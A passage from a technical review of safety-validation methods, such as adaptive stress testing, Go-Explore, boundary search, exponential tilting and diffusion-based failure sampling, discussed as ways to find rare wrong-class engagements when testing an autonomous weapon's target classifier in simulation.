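This treats every prediction as certain and ignores the model's uncertainty about where the boundary lies. A weapons tester could avoid this, as Dubourg and colleagues did, by using the fitted model only to choose runs and estimating the failure probability from real failures. The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown, so nobody can check how close the estimate was.

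A missed runway is also an easier failure to find than a wrong-class engagement, in which a weapon must assign one particular wrong label and then act on it. The failure region was probably also large. In a test problem that Moss and colleagues built with a similarly shaped region, about a third of evenly spread runs failed. Direct sampling from that problem's operational distribution gave no usable estimate after 252,500 runs, so a failure can be very rare in service and still fill much of the search space. The number of runs needed to fit a boundary depends mainly on how much of the search space fails, which is why the method does well on path A.

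### Adaptive stress testing with and without a distance

A fitted boundary model describes each scenario with a short list of numbers. A long engagement may have new disturbances at every step, which quickly makes the list too long. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose a disturbance at each step. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, which should lead it to the most likely failure.

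Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives −d, where d is the miss distance.
- At every other step, the agent receives log p(x), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

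Among failing runs, the total is therefore highest for the most likely one. When there is no miss distance, the tester replaces −d with a large negative constant. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the penalty as −α − βf(s), where α is the constant and f(s) is an optional measure of how far the final state s was from failure. Setting β to zero removes the distance term.

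The constant penalty alone guides the agent worse than a plateau would. On path A, log p(z) is −z²/2 − 0.92. With a penalty of 1,000 for a safe run and a reward of zero for a failure, the totals are −1,000.9 at z = 0, −1,012.0 at z = 4.7 and −12.2 at z = 4.76. The failure has the best total, but among safe runs the total gets worse as z approaches the threshold. An agent that has not yet seen a failure therefore learns to choose ordinary disturbances, which moves it away from the failure.

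Adding a penalty of β times the distance 4.75 − z changes the slope of the safe part to β − z. If β is 1, the best safe run is at z = 1, and the agent can still get stuck there. The reward rises all the way to the failure only if β is at least 4.75. A perfect measure of distance can therefore fail to guide the search if its weight is too small.

Lee and colleagues also show how to test sealed software. The agent chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step instead of setting the disturbances directly. The simulator then has to return only the probability of the step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance if one is defined. A weapon supplier could provide this without revealing any class scores.

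### Go-Explore

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, looked for an algorithm that could cope without the distance term. Go-Explore had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before earning any reward. In their version, it searches as follows:

1. Save points reached in earlier runs as "cells". Each cell stands for a time step and a rounded-off disturbance, and stores the sequence of disturbances that led to it.
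2. Pick a cell at random, favouring those with a high estimated value and those that the search has rarely visited or chosen.
3. Replay the stored disturbances to return to exactly that point.
4. Continue with random disturbances, and save any new cells. If the run reaches a known cell with a better score or in fewer steps, replace the old version.

Once the search has found a failing run, a second phase, the backward algorithm, tries to find a similar run that still fails but is more likely. It trains a neural network to choose disturbances, starting from the last step of the failing run and then from earlier and earlier steps.

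The researchers tested this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. At each step, the agent set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The researchers compared Go-Explore with deep reinforcement learning and with Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most promising sequences of disturbances found so far. Each method had 100 iterations.

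| Scenario | Distance in reward | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 50 | failure found | failure found | failure found |
| Medium | no | 50 | none | failure found | failure found |
| Hard | no | 100 | none | none | failure found |

Where more than one method succeeded, Go-Explore found the least likely failures. Deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failure in the easy scenario, and tree search found a more likely failure than Go-Explore did in the medium scenario. The backward algorithm found more likely versions of the failures in every case.

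The hard scenario differs from the medium one only in its shorter time steps, so the agent must make twice as many choices in the same five seconds. This matters for weapons because a search that can return to a half-disturbed track may build up a long-lasting disturbance more easily than one that always starts over.

However, the evidence comes from one car and one crossing, and Koren and Kochenderfer did not include plain random sampling. Tree search also tries random disturbances, so its failure in the hard scenario suggests that random sampling would have struggled there too. A safe run still doesn't show Go-Explore which cells are closer to a failure, so it succeeds by exploring widely. If only a few of a million cells lead to the wrong label, Go-Explore could take a very long time to find one.

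### Searching for places where the outcome flips

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a tool for naval test ranges that searches for performance boundaries instead of failures. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) defines a performance boundary as a region where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. For example, moving an obstacle slightly can turn a successful mission into a collision. Mullins and colleagues argue that expensive field tests should concentrate on such regions, because there is little to learn where the outcome is almost certain.

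The tool's best search method scores each candidate scenario by its nearest neighbours among the tests so far:

score = u^g · d^v.

Here d is the average distance to the neighbours, u is the share of pairs of neighbours with different outcomes, and g and v set the balance between d and u. With four neighbours, u is 0.67 if two failed, 0.5 if one failed and 0 if none failed. The search therefore tends to pick scenarios with mixed results around them and few tests nearby. Before the first failure, u is zero everywhere, so all candidates get the same score and the search is on a plateau again.

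In the main simulation study, Mullins varied 18 inputs, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the time window for sending data. An underwater vehicle had to complete a mission without breaking safety rules, which gave four possible outcomes. Mullins ran a million simulations with the adaptive search and a million with an evenly spread design. Once invalid scenarios were removed, the adaptive search had 20 per cent fewer runs than the even design on the most common boundary and at least 50 per cent more on the others. Its runs were also about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average.

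The developers had deliberately given the vehicle poor decision-making so that the four outcomes would occur at more similar rates. A mature weapon would produce far fewer failures to learn from. But the tester could add outcomes that occur more often, such as "labelled the airliner a fighter and held fire". The search would then have boundaries to follow before the first wrong-class engagement. Choosing these outcomes, however, again requires a guess about what leads to the failure.

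In November 2017, the same team tested scenarios from its simulated search with a real vehicle at a naval range in Keyport. It chose five pairs from 120,000 simulated runs, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. Two pairs matched the simulation, although bad weather limited one of them to a single run. In another pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then followed a different path. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team moved them further apart. The real currents and the vehicle's speed differed from those in the simulator.

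These results are encouraging for weapons testers because they show that a boundary found in simulation can carry over to a military vehicle, although it can shift. If a boundary encloses only a small region, a shift of the same size could leave the chosen scenario outside it.

### What additional inputs cost

Fitted models need many more runs as the number of inputs grows. On made-up functions with sharp boundaries, Mullins's search covered the boundaries in under 1,000 runs with two inputs, but with three inputs it needed more than 10,000 runs to cover 90 per cent of them.

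The best evidence for five inputs comes from *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Tu, Suo and colleagues. They fitted a Gaussian process to tests of a motion planner in ten driving scenarios, with 1,000 runs in each. The model identified about 59 per cent of the failing region on average, compared with 25 per cent for a grid. About 6 per cent of the scenarios it predicted would pass were failures.

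The conditions were also easier than in a wrong-class search. The model learned from the smallest distance to another vehicle, not from pass or fail alone, and it classed 18.5 per cent of the search space as failing. If 1,000 runs with a continuous score miss two fifths of such a large region, a search with only pass or fail results would probably miss a larger share of a small one.

Simple geometry explains much of this. Suppose a failure occurs only when every input is in one particular half of its range. Failures then fill a quarter of the search space with two inputs, 1/32 with five, and 1/262,144 with 18. More inputs also require more computation. Moss and colleagues used a grid of 250,000 points for the runway detector, but the same spacing with five inputs would need about 3 × 10¹³ points. They suggest other sampling methods for such cases. Fitting a Gaussian process also takes about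 a thousand times as much computation when the number of runs grows tenfold.

Giving less weight to inputs that don't matter can help. Mullins trained a decision tree on the results so far to measure how much each input affected the outcome, then scaled down the unimportant ones when calculating distances. Adding up to ten irrelevant inputs to a made-up function reduced the share of runs near a boundary by about 15 per cent with this step and about 90 per cent without it. But the tree can identify which inputs matter only after the runs have produced different outcomes.

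Even in the 18-input study, "close to a boundary" was a loose description. A distance of 0.01 on the search's scale was equivalent to changing the start time by about 27 minutes or moving an obstacle by 457 metres. Changes of that size in a radar track could produce a completely different encounter.

### How long until the first hit

A fitted model can't find the edge of a failing region until at least one run has landed inside it. For path B, the wait depends on how the tester represents the data link. If a swap has probability r in each run, the chance of seeing at least one in N runs is

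1 − (1 − r)^N.

The table uses this formula for four versions of the test. All four use a flight path where a swap leads to an engagement. In two of them, the search controls the delay of the link's position updates and spreads it evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, and any delay above 4 seconds can cause a swap.

| How the test represents the link | Chance of a swap per run | Runs for a 50 per cent chance of a hit | Runs for a 95 per cent chance |
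|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps occur at random, as often as in service | 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| The search sets the delay, and two other inputs must each be in a particular tenth of their range | 1 in 500 | 347 | 1,497 |
| The search sets the delay, and nothing else matters | 1 in 5 | 4 | 14 |
| The search switches a swap on or off | 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 |

For path B, the choice of inputs therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm.

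Spreading the runs evenly doesn't guarantee finding a failure. With five inputs, about 1,000 runs allow a grid with only four values of each input. A failing region nearly a quarter of the range wide in every input can fit between the grid points.

### When the same scenario can pass or fail

In the first version of the table, the model would also predict more failures near its first hit. That prediction would be wrong, because the swap happened by chance and had nothing to do with the flight path or the noise. The search would then use runs to refine a boundary that doesn't exist. Repeating the failed scenario ten times is an easy check. If it failed half the time, the probability of ten passes in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000.

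Random outcomes are less of a problem when the chance of failure depends on the inputs. Moss and colleagues tested a simulated agent that must work out where it is before it stops, with its starting position as the only input. The rarer of two failures, in which the agent never stopped, occurred in about 0.04 per cent of ordinary runs but in about 9 per cent of the runs that Bayesian safety validation chose. For random systems, the method weights the observed results instead of counting the model's predictions, so a wrong prediction can misdirect the search but isn't counted as a failure.

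Mullins studied a harder case, in which a made-up function had a fixed chance of returning the wrong outcome anywhere in the search space. The boundary search got much worse as this error rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent, although it still did better than evenly spread runs. Path B acts like a small error rate of this kind, and the search would treat each swap as a possible boundary.

With more noise, boundaries can stop being useful. When Mullins and colleagues increased the navigation error of their simulated underwater vehicle, passes and failures became so mixed that the tool labelled the entire search space a boundary. They solved this by returning to continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, which gave stable boundaries even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. This worked because the vehicle's decisions affected quantities that the testers could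 measure, whereas a swapped label may affect no such quantity until the weapon fires.

Fixing the simulator's random seed would make every run repeatable, but a fitted model would still have no boundary to learn, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances.

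## Does the surrogate score rank real failures ahead of safe runs?

Rewriting the rule, following the classifier margin and steering a sampler all rely on a surrogate score, a continuous quantity that guides the search in place of the yes-or-no failure. The fourth view is that the search should avoid such scores because they may mislead it. Which view is right for a given system depends on whether runs that end in a wrong-class engagement tend to be scored as more dangerous than runs that end safely.

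In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) derive a precise version of this condition. Their method, DiffTilt, draws scenarios with dangerous scores more often, and they prove when this makes failures more frequent among the scenarios drawn.

### How tilting changes the failure rate

Let S(x) be a score that is higher for more dangerous runs, such as the fire margin with its sign reversed. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each scenario by e^(βS(x)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

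p_β(x) = p(x) e^(βS(x)) / Z(β).

Here β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(β) is the average of e^(βS) under p. On path A, setting S = z and β = 4.75 gives the proposal from the third view, under which half the runs fail.

For a general score, let M_fail be the average of e^(βS) over failing runs and M_safe its average over safe runs, both under p. Tilting multiplies the total probability of the failing runs by M_fail/Z and that of the safe runs by M_safe/Z. Dividing one by the other gives

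odds of failure after tilting = odds before × M_fail / M_safe.

Failures therefore become more frequent exactly when M_fail is larger than M_safe. On the plateau, where every run has the same score, the two averages are equal and tilting changes nothing.

### The ranking condition

M_fail and M_safe depend on β, so a condition on the scores alone would be more convenient. Khandait and colleagues use first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, at every threshold, the share of failing runs that score at least that high is at least as large as the share of safe runs that do. Some safe runs may still outscore some failures.

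The proof is short if the score has finitely many values, s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ. For any group of runs, the average of e^(βS) is

e^(βs₁) + sum over k ≥ 2 of (e^(βs_k) − e^(βs_(k−1))) × (share of the group scoring at least s_k).

Every run contributes e^(βs₁), plus one further step for each higher level it reaches. If β is positive, every step is positive. By assumption, the share of runs reaching each level is at least as large among failing runs as among safe ones, so M_fail is at least M_safe, and it is larger if any of the shares differ. The result needs a positive β because a negative β would make the steps negative, although the paper's theorem allows any β for which Z is finite.

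A stronger result holds if every failing run outscores every safe run by at least m. The failure probability after tilting is then at least

1 / ( 1 + e^(−βm) (1 − P_fail)/P_fail ).

If P_fail is 1 in a million and m = 1, a β of 13.8 is enough to make at least half the draws failures.

Two conditions in the paper are misprinted. One is Assumption 1, which describes the score as positively correlated with failure. Its inequality puts the highest score of any safe run above the highest score of any failing run, so strong tilting would concentrate the draws on safe runs. The authors almost certainly meant the reverse. None of their proofs uses Assumption 1, so the error doesn't affect the theorems.

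The misprint in Corollary 1 matters more. For strong tilting to make nearly every draw fail, the lowest-scoring failure has to outscore the *highest*-scoring safe run, as the paper's Proposition 3 correctly requires. Besides dominance, the corollary requires it to outscore only the *lowest*-scoring safe run. Suppose two failing runs score 1 and 10, two safe runs score 0 and 10, and all four are equally likely. Both of the corollary's conditions hold, but strong tilting splits the draws evenly between the two runs that score 10, so half the draws are still safe.

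### Five runs in which tilting backfires

The fire margin can violate the ranking condition in two ways. A misclassified airliner may pass too far from any defended site for the weapon to engage it, so a safe run gets a dangerous score. When the data link swaps identities (path B), the classifier's margin stays large even though the weapon fires, so a failure gets a safe score. These five invented runs, all equally likely, include both problems. The score is the fire margin with its sign reversed, and β is 1.

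| Run | Score | Outcome | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner classified correctly | −3 | safe | 20% | 1.5% |
| Noisy return, still classified correctly | −1 | safe | 20% | 11.1% |
| Labelled "missile", but far from any site | +1 | safe | 20% | 81.9% |
| Identities swapped | −3 | weapon fires | 20% | 1.5% |
| Identities swapped, some noise | −2 | weapon fires | 20% | 4.1% |

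Tilting reduces the share of failures from 40 to 5.6 per cent. A larger β would reduce it further.

If the flight path in the third run passes closer to a site, the weapon fires there too, and failures make up 60 per cent of the runs before tilting and 87 per cent after it. The scores still don't satisfy dominance, because half of the safe runs score at least −1 but only a third of the failing runs do. Dominance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for tilting to raise the failure rate. The higher failure rate would also mislead the tester, since the identity swaps have become just as rare as in the first version.

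The search can be restricted to flight paths on which a wrong label leads to an engagement, as Dreossi and colleagues did for braking. This removes the first problem but not the second, because a swapped track with no noise has the same score as an ordinary one.

### What DiffTilt did with a flat score

DiffTilt first trains a diffusion model on random runs of the system to generate plausible pairs of inputs and resulting behaviour. During the search, a small neural network learns from the runs so far to predict the score, and the slope of the predicted score steers the diffusion model towards more dangerous pairs. The simulator then runs the chosen input, so a bad prediction wastes a simulation but can't produce a false counterexample.

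Khandait and colleagues tested this on the simulated car's gear rules, with ten campaigns per setting and at most 46 simulations in each. DiffTilt never found a violation of AT51 or AT54, whether they had trained the diffusion model on 500 runs or 4,000. They attribute this to flat scores, which don't rank the runs. But DiffTilt found a violation of AT52, whose failures are more common, in every campaign, and with the larger training set it needed only about three simulations. Flat scores can't be the only obstacle, since DiffTilt also never found a violation of the speed rule AT1, which has a continuous margin.

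A better score helped a great deal in another test, where a "failure" meant that a simulated tractor and trailer reached a parking position. With tight tolerances and no obstacles, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten campaigns and FReaK in one. DiffTilt's score measured progress towards the goal along the whole route, while FReaK could use only the temporal-logic rule. The result is therefore evidence for a well-chosen score at least as much as for tilting. The simulation counts also leave out the 4,000 training runs.

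### How often classifiers are confidently wrong

A simulator has the true class of every object, so a confident mistake gets a fire margin far below zero and ranks as dangerous once the search finds it. But if the nearby runs have margins well above zero, the score won't guide the search to it. When testers instead choose among recorded radar tracks whose true class nobody has checked, they have only the classifier's confidence to go by. Most research on this subject concerns this situation.

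Confident errors are uncommon but easy to find in ordinary image classifiers. *CropCop* (2026) counts them for a compressed model that sorts plant images into 120 classes. On its internal test set, 82 wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95, including 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. With a threshold chosen to accept about 95 per cent of the images, 1 in 300 accepted answers was wrong. That error rate is good for plant health, but it is thousands of times the rate of path A.

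In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier averaged 98.1 per cent confidence on 1,000 images but labelled 92.4 per cent of them correctly. *RAT* (2025) compares several scores by their AUROC, the chance that a random error is scored as more suspicious than a random correct answer. All of them were worse at separating errors from correct answers when the comparison covered only high-confidence predictions, the range in which a mature weapon would mostly operate.

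### When conditions differ from the training data

The evidence closest to weapons comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), which trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images from the training scenes but 22.8 per cent in scenes the networks had not seen. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy in the unseen scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

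Gaps in the training data also made the network misclassify objects. In one experiment, most vehicle types had training images from the test angle, but a few had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised those few 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from the test angle, and it assigned most of their images to the better-covered types. An airliner seen from an unfamiliar angle might be misclassified as a missile for the same reason.

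Shaya reports accuracy but not confidence, so the study doesn't show whether these errors had large margins. It does show that a network's scores can depend heavily on clutter. A score that ranks runs well in a simulator with familiar backgrounds may rank them badly over a different coastline.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how well classifiers that decline to answer when unsure rank their wrong answers ahead of their correct ones. They compared each classifier with an ideal one that would decline all its wrong answers first. The classifiers fell further behind the ideal as images were corrupted more severely, and also when tested on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data.

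### How well uncertainty finds faults

Test-selection studies measure how soon a tester would find errors when checking inputs in order, starting with the most uncertain. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 22 ways of ordering inputs with their own method, DuFP, on four image and two text datasets. They scored each ordering by how early the errors appeared, with random order scoring 50. In the table, "margin" orders inputs by the gap between the two highest confidences. DuFP adds a measure of how unusual an input is for its predicted class. Half the inputs in each attacked set are ordinary, and the other half are ones the researchers manipulated to cause errors.

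| Dataset | Margin: clean | Margin: corrupted | Margin: attacked | DuFP: clean | DuFP: corrupted | DuFP: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 49.8 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.8 | 87.8 | 50.4 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| AGNews | 85.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
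| DBPedia | 90.8 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

On clean data, the margin ranks errors well. A perfect ranking would still score below 100 because the errors take up part of the list. The maximum is 97.7 for clean SVHN images, where 4.6 per cent are errors, and it would be 75 if half the inputs were errors. Part of the decline on corrupted and attacked data may reflect this lower maximum. But a random ranking scores 50 whatever the error rate, and the margin scored close to 50 on three of the attacked image sets.

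Deliberate attacks matter for weapons because an opponent may use jamming or decoys. The attacks on the image sets altered individual pixels, which takes finer control than a jammer would usually have. On ImageNet-100, they barely affected the ranking. The results show that a margin can become useless for ranking when someone chooses the disturbance, but they don't show how often this would happen to a radar classifier.

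No score was best on every dataset. An old coverage measure, which tracks how many of the network's neurons an input activates, beat DuFP on attacked SVHN images with a score of 69.4, but it did worse than random on three of the six clean sets. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, also found that the best method depended on the task.

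### Three ways to repair a score

Supporters of margins can reply that testers can recalibrate the raw score, combine it with other scores or learn a new one from observed failures.

Recalibration adjusts confidences so that, for example, answers with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. This helps an operator interpret the number but does little for a search. Rabanser and Papernot point out that an adjustment that always maps higher confidences to higher ones leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore can't change whether failing runs rank ahead of safe ones. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the raw class scores by a constant T. For a search on the fire margin, this is the same as dividing β by T.

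Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under changes such as new scanners and locations. For single models, adding a few unrelated texture photographs to the calibration data gave the best-calibrated confidences under these changes, but often worsened calibration on familiar data. Averaging several models improved calibration in both cases. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, averaging five networks also improved the ranking more than any other method, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged. A tester with several versions of the classifier therefore has more to gain from averaging their scores than from recalibrating one.

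Adding a second score can catch failures that the first misses only if it carries new information. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most measures of distance between an input and the training data repeat what confidence already captures. They kept only the part of the network's internal features that varies little between the classes and measured how unusual that part was for the predicted class. Adding this measure to confidence improved the ranking or left it unchanged in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual images, though the gains were small where confidence already worked well. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a distance score made error detection worse, perhaps because the score measured distance to the centre of the predicted class and so mostly repeated the confidence.

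Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, combined the margin with how much predictions changed across 30 versions of the network saved during training. This improved their measure of fault discovery within the first 500 tests by 4.9 to 20.6 per cent over competing methods. A weapons tester would need the supplier to have kept such versions. None of these combinations would reveal an identity swap unless it included a score from the data link, such as the delay in its updates.

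Learning a score from failures can change the ranking more. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tests a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from pairs of images. Among pairs with similar confidence, the network's own confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 47 to 64 per cent, while a separate failure-prediction model reached 82 to 92 per cent. The network is not a classifier. It also failed on about a third of the pairs, which gave the separate model many failures to learn from. A mature weapon would produce few failures, and training a score on path A alone would not teach it to rank identity swaps as dangerous.

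### A test for a particular system

A tester can check the surrogate score by collecting failures without using it, then comparing their scores with those of safe runs. Failures found by following the score would bias the comparison, because the search selected them for scoring high. The failures could instead come from evenly spread scenarios, faults that engineers inject into the data link, or incidents in field trials. To test the score on unfamiliar objects, the tester could borrow the design of *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), which withholds cargo ships, fishing vessels or tankers from the classifier, one class at a time.

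AUROC is the probability that the surrogate score ranks a randomly chosen failing run ahead of a randomly chosen safe run, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 0.25 for the five runs in the table. With 30 independent failures and many more safe runs, a tester can estimate a true value near 0.5 to within about 0.1. Collecting 30 failures as rare as path B by direct sampling would take about 300,000 runs, so the tester would usually have to inject faults or amplify the disturbances.

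A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that tilting will help. Suppose two failing runs both score 1, and three safe runs score 0, 0 and 5. The AUROC is 0.67, but tilting with β = 1 reduces the share of failures from 40 to 3.5 per cent, because the safe run that scores 5 gets nearly all the draws. The tester should therefore also calculate M_fail/M_safe for the β that the campaign will use.

Both figures should be calculated separately for each kind of failure. If 27 of the 30 failures came from the classifier and had an AUROC of 1, and the other 3 were identity swaps with an AUROC of 0.5, the combined AUROC would be 0.95 even though the score ranked swaps against safe runs no better than chance.

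## Are the failures found the ones that would happen in service?

Even a score that ranks runs well can lead testers to failures that would hardly ever happen in service. The campaign described earlier, which changes only the mean of the sensor disturbance z, shifting it to 4.75, gives a failure probability of about 1 in a million when the true value is about 1 in 10,000.

It goes wrong because it does nothing to make identity swaps (path B) more common. Even with 1,000 runs, the chance of drawing no swap is

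(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

About nine in ten campaigns would therefore miss path B, even though the weapon would fire on the airliner in about 500 runs in each campaign.

The 500 failures are real, but eliminating path A would lower the failure rate by only 1 per cent, because 99 of every 100 wrong-class engagements in service would come from identity swaps. A failure is representative if its kind makes up a substantial share of the failure distribution (the operational distribution restricted to runs that fail). None of the path A failures is representative by this standard.

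### More collisions, but less likely ones

A test on commercial software shows how far the number of failures and their likelihood can diverge. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At every time step, the search adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

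They compared direct sampling with two methods that learn. One was adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent earns more for likelier errors. The other was diffusion-based failure sampling, which works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of error sequences from the operational distribution and run them.
2. Keep the 30 per cent of runs in which the vehicles came closest to each other.
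3. Train a diffusion model to generate similar error sequences.
4. Draw the next batch from the model, and repeat.

These rounds resemble those of the cross-entropy method, but unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
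| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Each learning method had already trained on 1,000 runs, so it used 1,300 in total, still fewer than direct sampling. A tester who only counted collisions would choose adaptive stress testing, which found about 30 times as many. But the log-probabilities, which sum log p over a run's time steps, suggest that its collisions required much less likely errors.

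These totals make collisions look more likely than they should when compared with complete safe runs. Warner and colleagues point out that an ordinary run adds up log p over its whole length, whereas a run that ends in a collision stops there. With their noise settings, log p is at most about −0.23 at any step, so every further step lowers the total. This bias weakens the paper's claim that diffusion-based sampling found failures about as likely as ordinary runs. The comparison between the two learning methods is fairer, although it still favours whichever method causes earlier collisions.

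The errors also suggest that adaptive stress testing added unnecessary disturbance. To cause a collision, the errors had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. The agent first shifted it to the right, which made the sequence less likely without helping to cause the crash. The failures it found also tended to follow a single pattern.

The reward settings affected this trade-off. In short trials before the main experiment, a penalty of 1,000 for a safe run led to collisions in 72 per cent of runs, with an average log-probability of −2,124. A penalty of 10,000 raised the collision rate to 96 per cent but lowered the log-probability to −5,360. Results for penalties between these two were uneven, but a tester who raises the penalty to find more failures may find less likely ones.

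The main limitation for a weapons tester is that collisions have a continuous margin, the smallest distance between the vehicles, which both learning methods used as a guide. With a pass-or-fail rule, diffusion-based sampling would stall on tied runs, just as the cross-entropy method does.

The true mix of failures is also unknown. With zero collisions in 2,000 runs, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 670. The log-probabilities help compare individual failures, but they can't be used to detect a kind of failure that neither method found.

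Even the comparison between individual failures depends on the noise model. Warner and colleagues chose a normal distribution to represent the largest errors that a specification would allow, so that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. They didn't measure a real sensor's errors. This is a sensible way to get a cautious failure rate, but it can distort the mix of failures. If the true standard deviation of z on path A were 0.9 instead of 1, path A would be about 16 times rarer, but identity swaps would be just as common.

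### Checking against known failures

Researchers need a large sample of real failures to check whether a method produces representative ones. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) obtained one by running about 771 million direct simulations over three weeks. In each, a car crossed an intersection while its sensor misjudged the position and speed of another vehicle. They collected at least 1,000 collisions for each of the four roads the other vehicle could come from.

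They then used density and coverage to compare these with the failures generated by a diffusion model and by the cross-entropy method. Density is high when the generated failures resemble common real ones. Coverage measures how much of the variety among real failures the generated ones capture.

| Other vehicle's road | True collision rate | Density: diffusion | Density: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
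|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | no failures | 0.80 | no failures |

On the east road, the cross-entropy method produced many failures of two kinds that rarely happened in direct simulation. On the west road, it largely missed two kinds that were common. The west road result is the closest measured equivalent of a campaign that misses path B. Density alone is a poor check, because the method had its highest density on the west road, where its coverage was lowest. But a tester needs a sample of real failures to calculate coverage, and collecting one for the west road alone took 50 million simulations.

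The diffusion model did better on both measures everywhere, but it still covered less than half the variety of failures on the west road. The number of failures was again a poor guide to their quality. On the north road, 1.3 per cent of the cross-entropy method's runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.5 per cent of the diffusion model's, but the cross-entropy method's failures were much less representative.

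This study has the same limitation for weapons, because distance guided both methods. The researchers also made the sensor noise large enough to produce a workable number of collisions.

Common failures can also crowd out rare ones. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried to train one diffusion model for all four roads. Failures from the north road soon dominated its training data, and the model overlooked those from the other roads. They solved this by training a separate model for each road.

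The single model's bias was partly accurate. If vehicles come equally often from each road, the north road accounts for about 87 per cent of all collisions and the south road for 0.2 per cent. But a test set that contains only north-road collisions won't help engineers prevent south-road collisions.

A weapons tester could likewise run a separate campaign for each route to a wrong-class engagement. To get the overall failure rate, the tester would multiply the failure rate on each route by how often its conditions occur in service, then add the results. The routes are easy to list in advance at an intersection with four roads, but harder to list for a weapon, because the tester may not know that the data link can cause a failure.

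### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search can also find failures that are likely but of little use to engineers. In four of the nine collisions that Warner and colleagues found with diffusion-based sampling, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to solve this problem by changing the reward. In one test, two cars approached a crossing with two pedestrians. With the ordinary reward, in all 25 failures they collected, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had stopped well before the crossing.

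Their first change gave the agent a bonus for variety, which grew with the average distance between the paths in a new failure and those in earlier ones. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were still the pedestrian's fault. In four others the front car failed to brake enough, and in six the second car got too close to the front car.

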